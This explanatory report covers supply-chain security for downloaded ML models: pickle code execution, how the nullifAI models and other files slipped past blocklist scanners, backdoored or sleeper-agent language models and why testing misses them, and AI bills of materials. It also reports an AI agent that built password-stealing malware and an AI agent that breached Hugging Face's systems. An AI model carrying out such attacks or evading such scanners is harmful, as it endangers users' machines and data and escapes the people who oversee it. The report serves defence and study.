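# Supply-chain security for machine-learning models: bills of materials, provenance and backdoor scanning

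## What a downloaded model contains and how it can be compromised

Supply-chain security for machine-learning models deals with the risks of running a model that somebody else trained. Many AI companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the company releases the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model computes. Other people then train these models further, shrink them or combine them. They usually publish the results on a hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone with an account can upload a model. Users who download these models have to decide whether to trust files from people they have usually never met.

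A developer who wants a coding assistant that runs on the company's own machines might find a fine-tune on Hugging Face. A fine-tune is an existing model (the base model) that somebody has trained further on new data, in this case a collection of programming exercises. One line of code downloads the fine-tune and loads it into memory.

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the hub's autumn figures. More than 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen family of models, though Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a count of over 300,000. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the repositories added in September, so a person may never have looked at the files in some of them.

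Business use has grown quickly too. Databricks, a data company whose customers can reach many models through one gateway, saw the open-weight share of traffic rise from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). On a similar gateway run by the web company Vercel, open-weight models handled 56% of all tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Both figures measure traffic, and Databricks counts only models it hosts itself, so they show how heavily open-weight models are used but not how many companies download and run them.

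### The files

PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files*, a page in the language-model toolkit's documentation, lists the fourteen files in the package for one small, well-known model. Four of them hold the weights, which are roughly seven billion numbers at two bytes each, or about 14 gigabytes in all. An index file records which of the four holds each block of numbers.

The other files are much smaller, but the model cannot run properly without most of them. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the configuration file, 680 bytes here, as the model's blueprint. It specifies details such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The loading program uses it to build an empty model, then fills in the weights. The tokenizer files set out how to cut text into tokens and number them. Chat models also need a chat template, a short script that combines the system's instructions and the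 user's messages into the single string that the model reads. An attacker can alter this template without touching the weights. The model card is a page on which the publisher describes the model, its intended uses and sometimes its base model and training data.

Some packages also include Python code. A configuration file can describe a standard design, but a developer who invents a new kind of layer has to include the code for it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined five model-sharing platforms and analysed around 45,000 repositories that contained such code. In Hugging Face's transformers, the most common loading library, the code runs only if the user switches on the "trust_remote_code" option, and it then has all the privileges of any other program on the machine. Weight files in the pickle format can also contain code, so the library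 prefers a newer format, safetensors, where it is available.

### The chain behind the files

The single repository the developer sees is the work of several parties. Somebody collected training data, a company trained the base model, and a fine-tuner adapted it. Others may have added to it, merged it with something else or compressed it before it reached the hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pretraining (further general training on large amounts of text), 4% to compressed copies and 7% to models that had gone through two or more rounds of such changes.

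Tampering can begin with the training data. Base models learn from text scraped off the public web, so an attacker can publish documents there and wait for them to be collected. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes a less obvious route. Some large datasets are spread over many web domains, and anyone who buys an expired domain can serve altered content to every developer who still fetches that part of the dataset.

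At the company that trains the base model, its own staff have the best opportunity to tamper with it. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code, though they note that public information on the case is limited. A fine-tuner has just as much control over the next stage and need not work for a company. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) also lists as a threat a well-meaning user who accidentally fine-tunes a model on poisoned data.

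Many fine-tuners publish a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead of a whole model. LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to selected weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter is a small separate file, and whoever writes it can change the model's behaviour without altering a byte of the base model. Other developers merge models by combining the weights of several fine-tunes arithmetically, such as by averaging them. A merged model can inherit problems from any of the models used to make it.

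A model may then be quantised, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes up about a quarter of the space and runs on cheaper hardware. The person who makes the quantised copy often has no connection to the base model's developer or the fine-tuner. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds, is the third-largest source of derivative models, according to a summer 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Quantisation changes practically every number, so a user cannot compare the copy with the original byte by byte, and someone dishonest could make other changes while converting the model. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has been quantised. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single standard label for quantisation on Hugging Face, so it had to infer it from tags and model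 names.

Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways to compromise models distributed through the hub. An attacker can copy a harmless model, add hostile code and upload the result as an improved version. An attacker can also hijack a trusted publisher's account, or alter the files on their way to the user, for example in a mirror or a cache. The platform itself can also be attacked. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz exploited weak separation between Hugging Face's customers to reach other people's models, including private ones.

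The last link in the supply chain is the program that loads and runs the model, and its safeguards can have bugs too. CERT/CC, a US clearing house for software flaws, published an advisory about a function in Hugging Face's transformers library that saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before checking whether the user had agreed to trust it. The file did not run without consent, and Hugging Face rated the flaw as low in severity and fixed it in September 2026.

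### Four separate questions

A developer who asks whether a model is "safe" is really asking several things:

1. Does loading the files run hostile code?
2. Are these the files that the publisher released?
3. Is the stated origin true?
4. Does the model misbehave under some hidden condition?

Antivirus-style scanning looks for hostile code in the files, while cryptography can help show whether the files are the publisher's own. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and constructing a different file with the same hash should be infeasible. A hash only helps if the user has the right value to compare against, and an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash. To prevent this, the publisher can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the hash. Anyone who has the matching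 public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends a weaker protection for packages with Python code, which is to specify the exact revision to load by its hash so that the code cannot change after the developer has looked at it.

The stated origin, or provenance, is the record of who made a model, from what and by what process. For most models this record is the model card, which the publisher writes and nobody has to check. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that model cards get shorter from base model to fine-tune, and that more of their text is templated or automatically generated.

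Answering any one of these questions leaves the other three open. Suppose the developer's coding model stores its weights in safetensors and includes no Python. The fine-tuner signed it, the signature is valid, and the model card correctly names the base model and the programming exercises. But a stranger had added examples to those exercises that pair a certain phrase with insecure code, and the fine-tuner didn't notice. The model now writes insecure code when a prompt contains the hidden phrase, and the fine-tuner would deny this in good faith.

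Suppose instead that the exercises were clean but the fine-tuner was malicious and added a Python file that steals passwords. The signature would still be valid, the stated origin accurate and the weights harmless. In another case, a mirror offers last month's version under this month's name, so the files are not the ones the publisher released under that name, but they contain nothing hostile. In a third, the model card names the wrong base model, through carelessness or to get around a licence, and the package is otherwise fine.

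### Backdoors, and why ordinary testing misses them

The hidden condition needs a more exact definition. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input or setting meets a condition chosen by the attacker. That condition is the trigger, and what the model then does is the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write it as a conditional policy. A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible output y, given an input x. In a backdoored model, that probability comes from one of two distributions:

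p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the trigger T is in x

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour, which can be as good as any clean model's, and p_t is the target behaviour. The same weights produce both. No line of code tests for the trigger T, so a scanner that searches the files for malicious instructions will not detect the backdoor. The formula treats T as a string of text, but it also covers a topic, a writing style or a date if "T is in x" becomes "x meets condition T". Researchers also call such models sleeper agents.

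The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If an experimenter adds the trigger to 200 prompts and the model writes insecure code for 180 of them, the rate is 90%. This figure means little unless the same prompts are also tested without the trigger, because models also write insecure code by mistake. The rate also does not measure how easy the backdoor is to find, and one that succeeds every time can go unnoticed for years.

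Microsoft's summary of the research says that testing for known behaviours is "relatively straightforward", but that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. This normal behaviour makes backdoors hard to find by testing. Let q be the probability that a test prompt contains the trigger, and s the attack success rate. Each prompt then exposes the backdoor with probability qs, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − qs)^n. A tester needs about 3/(qs) prompts to bring the probability of missing it below 5%.

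If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears in one in a million ordinary prompts, and the attack works 90% of the time when it does, a tester would need about 3.3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. A more typical test of 10,000 prompts would have less than a 1% chance.

Random text is far less likely to reveal a trigger that never occurs in normal use. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a five-token trigger in one experiment and note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^22 five-token strings. Even if the trigger worked every time, a tester would need around 10^21 random prompts of 100 tokens each to find it, which would take some 33 million years at a million prompts a second. Some models respond to a fragment of the trigger, which can shorten the search enormously, but the tester can't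 know beforehand whether a given model will.

Both calculations also assume that the tester recognises the target behaviour when it appears. Anyone will notice if a model answers a coding request with abuse, but if it leaves out one check on user input in code that otherwise works, the tester will probably take the omission for an ordinary bug.

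## Malicious code in model files: the nullifAI case on Hugging Face

Malicious code in a model's files is easier to find than a backdoor in its weights, because it must consist of instructions that a program on the user's machine will execute. File scanning searches for such instructions. Hugging Face scans public repositories with its own tools and with Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI. Attackers have still got past these checks, mostly by using pickle, an old Python file format.

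### How a pickle runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, which hold a program's data, to a file. A pickle file contains a list of instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding an object. To load the file, a small interpreter in Python reads the opcodes one at a time and carries out each one before reading the next. Most opcodes do harmless jobs such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025) that a few can import almost any function on the machine and call it with arguments supplied in the file.

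These opcodes have a legitimate use. Some objects cannot be rebuilt from plain values alone, such as one that has to read its weights from a second file, so the programmer can specify a function for Python to call when it loads the object. Python does not check what that function does, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands. The commands run with the same permissions as the user's own program, before the user has typed a prompt.

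Security researchers have warned about the risks of pickle files since 2011, but PyTorch, the main library for building models, saves its files as pickles by default, normally inside a ZIP archive. As a result, millions of people have got used to loading pickles from strangers.

### Two models with a reverse shell

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickles began with a reverse shell, which is code that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and accept commands from it. Attackers use reverse shells because firewalls usually block unsolicited incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. The code in these two models adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to a fixed internet address.

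Picklescan, Hugging Face's pickle scanner, had flagged neither model. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI and published its analysis in February. It thought the most likely reason for the miss was that the uploader had compressed the files in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. But PyTorch's standard loading function could not open 7z files either, so a user who tried to load the models with it would have seen an error message and not been infected.

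The researchers also found a more serious weakness in how Picklescan handled broken files. Both pickles became invalid shortly after the hostile instructions. ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that wrote a short text file to disk, and Picklescan correctly raised a warning. The researchers then broke the pickle by adding one byte near its end, and Picklescan reported an error without mentioning the dangerous function. When they loaded the broken pickle, Python also ended with an error, but only after it had written the text file.

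Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before it searched for dangerous functions. Python's loader executes each instruction as it reads it, so damage at the end of a file doesn't stop code at the beginning from running. A scanner's results are only reliable if it reads a file the same way as the program that loads it.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken pickles. ReversingLabs reported no victims and thought the two models looked more like a trial of the method than a real attack.

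### Why blocklists fail

Picklescan reads a file's opcodes without executing them and checks the names of the functions the file would import against a blocklist of dangerous ones. This catches plenty of ordinary malware. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, far too small to contain a useful model.

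Picklescan's list of dangerous functions is weak because its maintainers have to think of every function an attacker might misuse, in Python itself and in all the libraries a user might have installed. ReversingLabs notes that researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had found functions that could run code but were missing from the list.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more flaws in Picklescan, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. JFrog, which sells its own scanner, reported them in June 2025. The maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September, and JFrog published the details in December.

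Two of the flaws resembled the nullifAI problem. Picklescan used a file's extension to determine how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents. If the extension was misleading, Picklescan failed with an error but PyTorch still loaded the file. Picklescan also failed when a ZIP archive contained a wrong checksum, a value used to detect damage, but PyTorch skips this check and would load the model. JFrog advises removing any model whose scan fails for any reason.

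The third flaw was that Picklescan matched only the exact names of forbidden modules, so it labeled functions from their submodules "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". This is less serious because the user still sees a warning, but harmless models routinely get the same label.

Kellas and colleagues tested another blocklist scanner, Protect AI's open-source ModelScan, on 84 malicious files, and it missed nine. Five called functions not on its list, and three loaded more code from elsewhere at run time. The ninth contained a false end marker, and ModelScan stopped reading there. Python's loader would have stopped there too, so that file could do harm only with the help of a second one.

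### Loading only what a model needs

An alternative is an allowlist, which permits a few known functions and rejects everything else. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, uses one. It blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. All 95 came from four of the 16 software libraries in the test. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, 15.4% contained at least one model that the loader would refuse.

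JFrog prefers a well-maintained blocklist to a strict allowlist, partly because developers may be tempted to turn a strict allowlist off. JFrog has a commercial interest in this view, but Kellas and colleagues describe a case that supports its point about allowlists. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, turned off the weights-only loader because their models would not load with it. One flair model has been downloaded more than a million times. Anyone who loads it has to rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which warns about suspicious imports even though the model is harmless. Kellas and colleagues had to inspect the file and flair's source code by hand to establish that it was harmless.

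PickleBall, their own tool, automates that work. It analyses the library's source code to determine which classes and functions its models could legitimately need, then writes an allowlist. This takes a median of 14 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes. If a model imports something not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the model tries to use it. It blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, with almost no loss of speed.

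The researchers had to manually edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall's analysis would work. An attacker might also be able to build something harmful out of permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack. If someone has tampered with the library itself, PickleBall will put the attacker's functions on the allowlist, as Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin point out in *SafePickle* (2026).

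SafePickle calculates each opcode's share of all the opcodes in a file and passes these shares to a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't need lists. Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained on part of the collection and tested on the rest. Their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones, taking less than a millisecond per file. It also detected all nine evasive files in a set that existing scanners could not process.

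It performed much worse on files from other sources. When Ohayon and colleagues ran it on PickleBall's collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the clean ones. Picklescan did better on both measures. The table compares the tools on that collection, whose files the two teams counted slightly differently.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files stopped | Clean files wrongly stopped | Tested by |
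|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Blocklist | 97% | 7% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 89% | 6% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 100% | 100% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Fixed allowlist | 100% | 38% | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 100% | 20% | Kellas and colleagues |
| SafePickle | Classifier | 93% | 39% | Ohayon and colleagues |

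The two ModelScan rows probably differ so much because Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue it listed, however minor, as an alarm. The figures may also overstate how well the blocklists perform, because earlier scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious files. The test does not include malware that no scanner has ever caught.

Ohayon and colleagues nonetheless rank SafePickle above PickleBall on this collection, with F1 scores of 81% and 76%. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But SafePickle's detection and false positive rates imply an F1 score of about 59%, so PickleBall seems to be ahead. They also did not test the classifier against an attacker who adjusts a file's opcode frequencies, which they leave to future work.

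### Safetensors

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to avoid the problem. A safetensors file contains the weights and a header describing how they are arranged, with no instructions for the loader to execute. The loader also rejects files with unexplained extra bytes. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and note that it has passed independent security audits.

The drawback is that the file contains only the weights, so a model with an unusual design still needs separate code. Pickle remains in use because it can conveniently store almost any Python object in a single file. In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle files.

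Companies now usually release large language models as safetensors, but models derived from them can reintroduce pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tunes of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file containing the training settings. A user who checks only the format of the weights could easily miss this file.

### Unsafe files and confirmed malware

Published counts of dangerous models on Hugging Face vary widely because they measure different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags anything that could execute arbitrary code, whatever its purpose, so these figures include many harmless models.

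JFrog (2026) reported 495 malicious models on the hub in its annual report in May, about a hundredth of the number Protect AI flagged. The companies used different methods at different times, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but other estimates also suggest that most warnings are false. Ohayon and colleagues say that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face are wrongly marked, and cite an earlier study based on manual checks of flagged files. JFrog says its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce there, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

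Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner would mostly raise false alarms. If 500 of 3 million models were malicious, a scanner with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 30,000 models, or 60 for every malicious one. Users who have seen dozens of false warnings are unlikely to take the next one seriously.

### Incidents in 2026

Almost all the malicious models that researchers had found on Hugging Face by 2025 carried their hostile code in pickle files, but several of the best-documented attacks of 2026 put it elsewhere.

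The most conspicuous case was a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without altering the repository. A scanner that examined the repository would not have detected the final program, because it wasn't stored there.

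The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script, all uploaded on 24 April. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it in May.

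In November, JFrog's researchers traced a fake Llama fine-tune to an AI agent, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The repository contained Python code that stole passwords and keys if the user had switched on "trust_remote_code". Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. The same account later uploaded a second malicious model with no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

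Later that month, a researcher who publishes a scanner for GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The title overstates the harm, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and downloading a model does not by itself infect anyone.

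Two of the five had a remote access trojan appended after the weights, in a part of the file that loading programs never read. The trojan could not start on its own, so the attacker later changed the chat template to make the model ask users to run the command that would launch it. Safetensors would have prevented the attacker from appending the trojan, since its loader rejects extra bytes, but safetensors models also come with chat templates that an attacker could change.

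Some reported incidents involving Hugging Face did not involve malicious models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes criminals who used the hub to store malware and stolen data. Others advertised fake game cheats through 3,501 Spaces, the small web apps that Hugging Face hosts (The Hacker News, *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware*, 2026). An AI agent also broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July, but the company told Axios that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026).

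### What a clean scan leaves open

A developer can guard against most of these attacks by choosing safetensors, leaving "trust_remote_code" off and not running scripts from the repository. A valid signature would add some assurance about who published the files. None of these measures reveals what the model has learned. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude weight tampering from PickleBall's scope, and safetensors stores backdoored weights just as it stores any others. A coding model with a hidden trigger phrase can therefore pass all these scanners.

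## A bill of materials for a fine-tuned model: SPDX and CycloneDX

If a coding model's backdoor came from a poisoned dataset, other models that learned from the same data may have it too. A written record of what went into each model can show which ones used that data, if the makers kept one and filled it in truthfully. Scanning the models' files will not provide this information.

Many software companies already keep software bills of materials (SBOMs) for ordinary programs. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of a program's components, usually with their versions, suppliers and licences. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, a company with SBOMs can search them for the affected version instead of inspecting every program it runs.

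An ordinary SBOM can describe the software around a model and list the weights as a file. But *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that an SBOM has no proper place for datasets, trained models or their fine-tuned versions. Model cards cover some of this, but mostly as free text and separately from the software. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) puts the model, its data and its software in one record and states how they relate.

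The two main formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, from the software-security nonprofit OWASP. Both began as formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs) and later added support for models.

### SPDX

SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) 3.0, released in April 2024, describes a product as a graph of elements, such as files, packages, people and organisations, connected by relationships. Sets of fields called profiles cover particular subjects, and two are for AI.

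The AI profile includes fields for a model's type, hyperparameters (training settings, such as the number of passes over the data), training process, test results, known limitations and energy use. The Dataset profile has fields for a dataset's size, its known biases, how the data was collected, cleaned and anonymised, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Names, versions, suppliers and download addresses come from the general part of SPDX, which works the same way for models as for other software.

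Each relationship has a starting element, a type and one or more target elements. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists the 59 types in the current version, 3.0.1. A model can be "trainedOn" one dataset, "testedOn" another and "descendantOf" a base model. It "contains" files and "dependsOn" a library. Most of the other types concern ordinary software, such as patches and vulnerabilities.

None of the 59 types is specific to fine-tuning. A fine-tune, a quantised copy and a merged model are all recorded as descendants of their base model, and only the text fields show which kind each one is. Version 3.1 should improve this. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, it adds ways to record fine-tuning lineage and fields for AI agents. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) counts 76 relationship types in the first release candidate, from January 2026. SPDX (2026) warned that some features of that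 draft might change or be removed before the final release.

### CycloneDX

CycloneDX has supported models since version 1.5 and calls its AI bill of materials an ML-BOM. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to write one in version 1.7.

The model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", and its entry contains most of the record. A package URL, or purl, identifies the model by host, publisher, name and revision. For a model on Hugging Face, the revision is the hash of a commit (a saved state of the repository), so the purl refers to one exact version.

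The entry's "modelCard" object holds the model's task, architecture, datasets, test scores, intended uses and limitations. The maker can describe a dataset briefly in this object, which suits private data or a filtered subset of a larger collection. The guide recommends a separate component for each dataset, with its own purl and history, because this leaves room to record fully where the data came from. A "pedigree" object lists the model's ancestors, and the guide recommends it for fine-tunes, adapters, quantised copies and format conversions.

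CycloneDX can also describe the training run, in a part of the record called "formulation". This part lists the hardware and software used and breaks the work into tasks with inputs, steps and outputs. SPDX has comparable build elements, which can also have inputs and outputs.

SPDX and CycloneDX record much of the same information, and Rajbahadur and colleagues say that companies usually choose between them according to their own priorities. SPDX has separate relationships for training and test data, while CycloneDX puts both in a single list in the model card, a difference that matters for tracing bad data. CycloneDX has standard labels for a model's tokenizer and chat template, which in SPDX are just files that the model contains.

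### A worked example

Suppose a small company builds a coding model called CodeHelper by training a LoRA adapter for Base-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. It trains the adapter on two public datasets, Exercises (programming problems with solutions) and BugFixes (faulty code with corrections). The company publishes the adapter with a tokenizer, a chat template and instructions to run everything with a particular inference library, the software that loads the model and generates its answers. The names are invented, but the entries follow the SPDX and CycloneDX formats.

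| Entry | What the record gives | SPDX relationship from CodeHelper | Place in CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHelper | Version, licence, test scores | (the model itself) | Main component |
| Base-7B | Publisher, exact revision | descendantOf, dependsOn | Pedigree, under ancestors |
| Adapter file | Hash | contains | Component of the model |
| Exercises | Source, revision, 40,000 examples | trainedOn | Dataset in the model card |
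| BugFixes | Source, revision, 12,000 examples | trainedOn | Dataset in the model card |
| Tokenizer | Hash | contains | Component with a tokenizer label |
| Chat template | Hash | contains | Component, plus a label on the model |
| Inference library | Name, version | dependsOn | Component and dependency |

Base-7B has two relationships because the adapter descends from it and needs it to run. A fully retrained copy would also descend from Base-7B but would run without it.

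In SPDX's JSON format, the link between the model and its training data looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:relationship-3",
  "creationInfo": "_:creationinfo",
  "from": "urn:example:codehelper-1.0",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
  "to": [
    "urn:example:exercises-rev2",
    "urn:example:bugfixes-rev5"
  ]
}
```

The long names are identifiers for the full entries on the model and the two datasets. The "creationInfo" line points to a note of who wrote the record and when.

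### Tracing a poisoned dataset

A few months later, a researcher discovers that revision 5 of BugFixes contains examples that somebody planted to create a backdoor. A bank that runs a dozen coding models, and has an SPDX record for each, wants to know which are affected.

The bank searches for every model with a "trainedOn" link to that revision and finds CodeHelper. It then searches for descendants of CodeHelper and finds two. One is a 4-bit copy, made by somebody else, whose record lists no training data. The other is a merge of CodeHelper with a mathematics model. The bank finds no descendants of those two, so it has three models to withdraw or examine.

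A fourth model was tested on BugFixes but not trained on it, so it does not appear in the search. The poisoned examples did not affect its weights, although its test scores may need to be rechecked. With CycloneDX's single list of datasets, the bank would have had to read beyond the list to tell this model from the others.

The models found by the search may not have a working backdoor, because a model can train on poisoned examples without learning the backdoor, and merging or further training may weaken it. But examining three models is much less work than twelve, and without the records the bank would have had no reason to suspect the 4-bit copy in particular.

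This only works if every record identifies the dataset in the same way. Names are not enough. One example in OWASP CycloneDX's guide mistakenly gives two datasets from different publishers the same name, "UltraFeed-back dataset". A search by name would return both, but their purls are correct and distinct. Another example lists a Llama model from Meta as an ancestor but leaves out its revision. If only one revision had been tampered with, the record would not show whether the fine-tune came from that revision.

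The search also covers only the records the bank has. CycloneDX lets the maker of a model list its known descendants, but the maker cannot list fine-tunes that other people have yet to publish. If the person who quantised CodeHelper had kept no record, or had not named CodeHelper in it, the bank would have missed the quantised copy.

### What the recipient can check

Anyone who downloads CodeHelper can verify part of its record in a few minutes by comparing the hashes listed for the adapter, the tokenizer and the chat template with those of the downloaded files. If the hashes match, these are the files the record describes, provided nobody has replaced the record as well.

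Base-7B is easy to check because CodeHelper is an adapter. The recipient can get the base model from its publisher and compare it with the revision in the record. If the company had instead published a full set of retrained weights, nearly every number could differ from the original, so a hash could not identify the base model. The recipient would need a lineage test, which compares the weights themselves for signs of a shared origin.

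As with any SBOM, a recipient can look up the inference library's version in a database of known flaws. CERT/CC, for example, described one such flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library. The recipient can also rerun the benchmarks and compare the scores, given enough computing time.

The listed training datasets, Exercises and BugFixes, are public, so the recipient can download both, check them against any published hashes and search them for suspicious examples. These checks establish what is in the datasets, but not whether the company trained CodeHelper on them, used those revisions, or removed low-quality examples as the record says.

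The recipient also cannot tell whether there was a third dataset. The company might have added a few hundred examples from a customer and forgotten to record them, or an employee might have added them secretly. The extra data would not change the adapter's size, which depends on its rank and the matrices it modifies, and every hash in the record would still be correct.

In principle, the recipient could repeat the training from the published data, code and settings. OWASP CycloneDX lists reproducibility among the purposes of an ML-BOM. But training on graphics processors often produces slightly different numbers each time, even with identical inputs, so a difference between the original and retrained adapters would not prove that the record was false. For a large base model, repeating the training would cost far more than most recipients could afford.

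CycloneDX lets a maker mark a list of parts as "complete". The recipient can check this for the files in a repository by looking at them, but has only the maker's word that a list of training data is complete.

### Why a false record passes validation

A program called a validator can check whether a record follows its format. It looks for misspelled field names, text where there should be a number, and missing mandatory entries. SPDX specifies the minimum and maximum number of times each property can appear, so a validator can check those counts too. The validator does not compare the record's contents with the model.

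The record would still be valid SPDX if the company deleted BugFixes from the "trainedOn" relationship above, or even deleted the whole relationship. For a record to conform to the profile, SPDX's *AI* page requires only that every model have one link to the licence found in its files and one to the licence that the record's author has concluded applies. SPDX's *Dataset* page sets the same two conditions for datasets. Individual fields can also be mandatory, and Rajbahadur and colleagues count five for models and six for datasets, but a link to the training data is not a condition of conformance.

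The examples that SPDX contributors publish show how little a record can contain. A minimal entry for a sentiment classifier on the SPDX AI Working Group's home page gives the model's version, its F1 score and the energy needed for one use, but no hash or training data. SPDX's technical team lists adding a hash and a supplier to one of its dataset examples as outstanding work.

CycloneDX recommends a model card for every model but does not require one. Official lists of minimum contents for a bill of materials, such as the G7's, are separate from both SPDX and CycloneDX.

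A validator that checks only an entry's format can miss honest mistakes as easily as lies. OWASP CycloneDX's guide shows how to record that Qwen-7B, a model from Alibaba, scored 58.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The same entry gives a confidence interval, the range that should contain the true score, of 94.28 to 95.72, far above the score itself. Whoever wrote the example seems to have mistaken the usual 95% confidence level for the score. With about 14,000 questions, the interval should run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. But the entry has the right fields and each contains text, as the format requires, so a validator would have no grounds to reject it.

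The sample entries for Qwen-7B are also inconsistent about how much text the model can handle. One gives a context length of 8,192 tokens, and another gives 32,768 as the length used in the model's original training. A program could compare these figures, but it would have to extract one of them from the middle of a sentence.

### Data from the whole web

CodeHelper's two datasets have names, revisions and a known number of examples. Base-7B was trained on a large part of the public web, and its maker could not describe that data in the same way even if it wanted to. OWASP CycloneDX's sample record for Qwen-7B describes the training data as "a large volume of data, including web texts, books, codes, etc."

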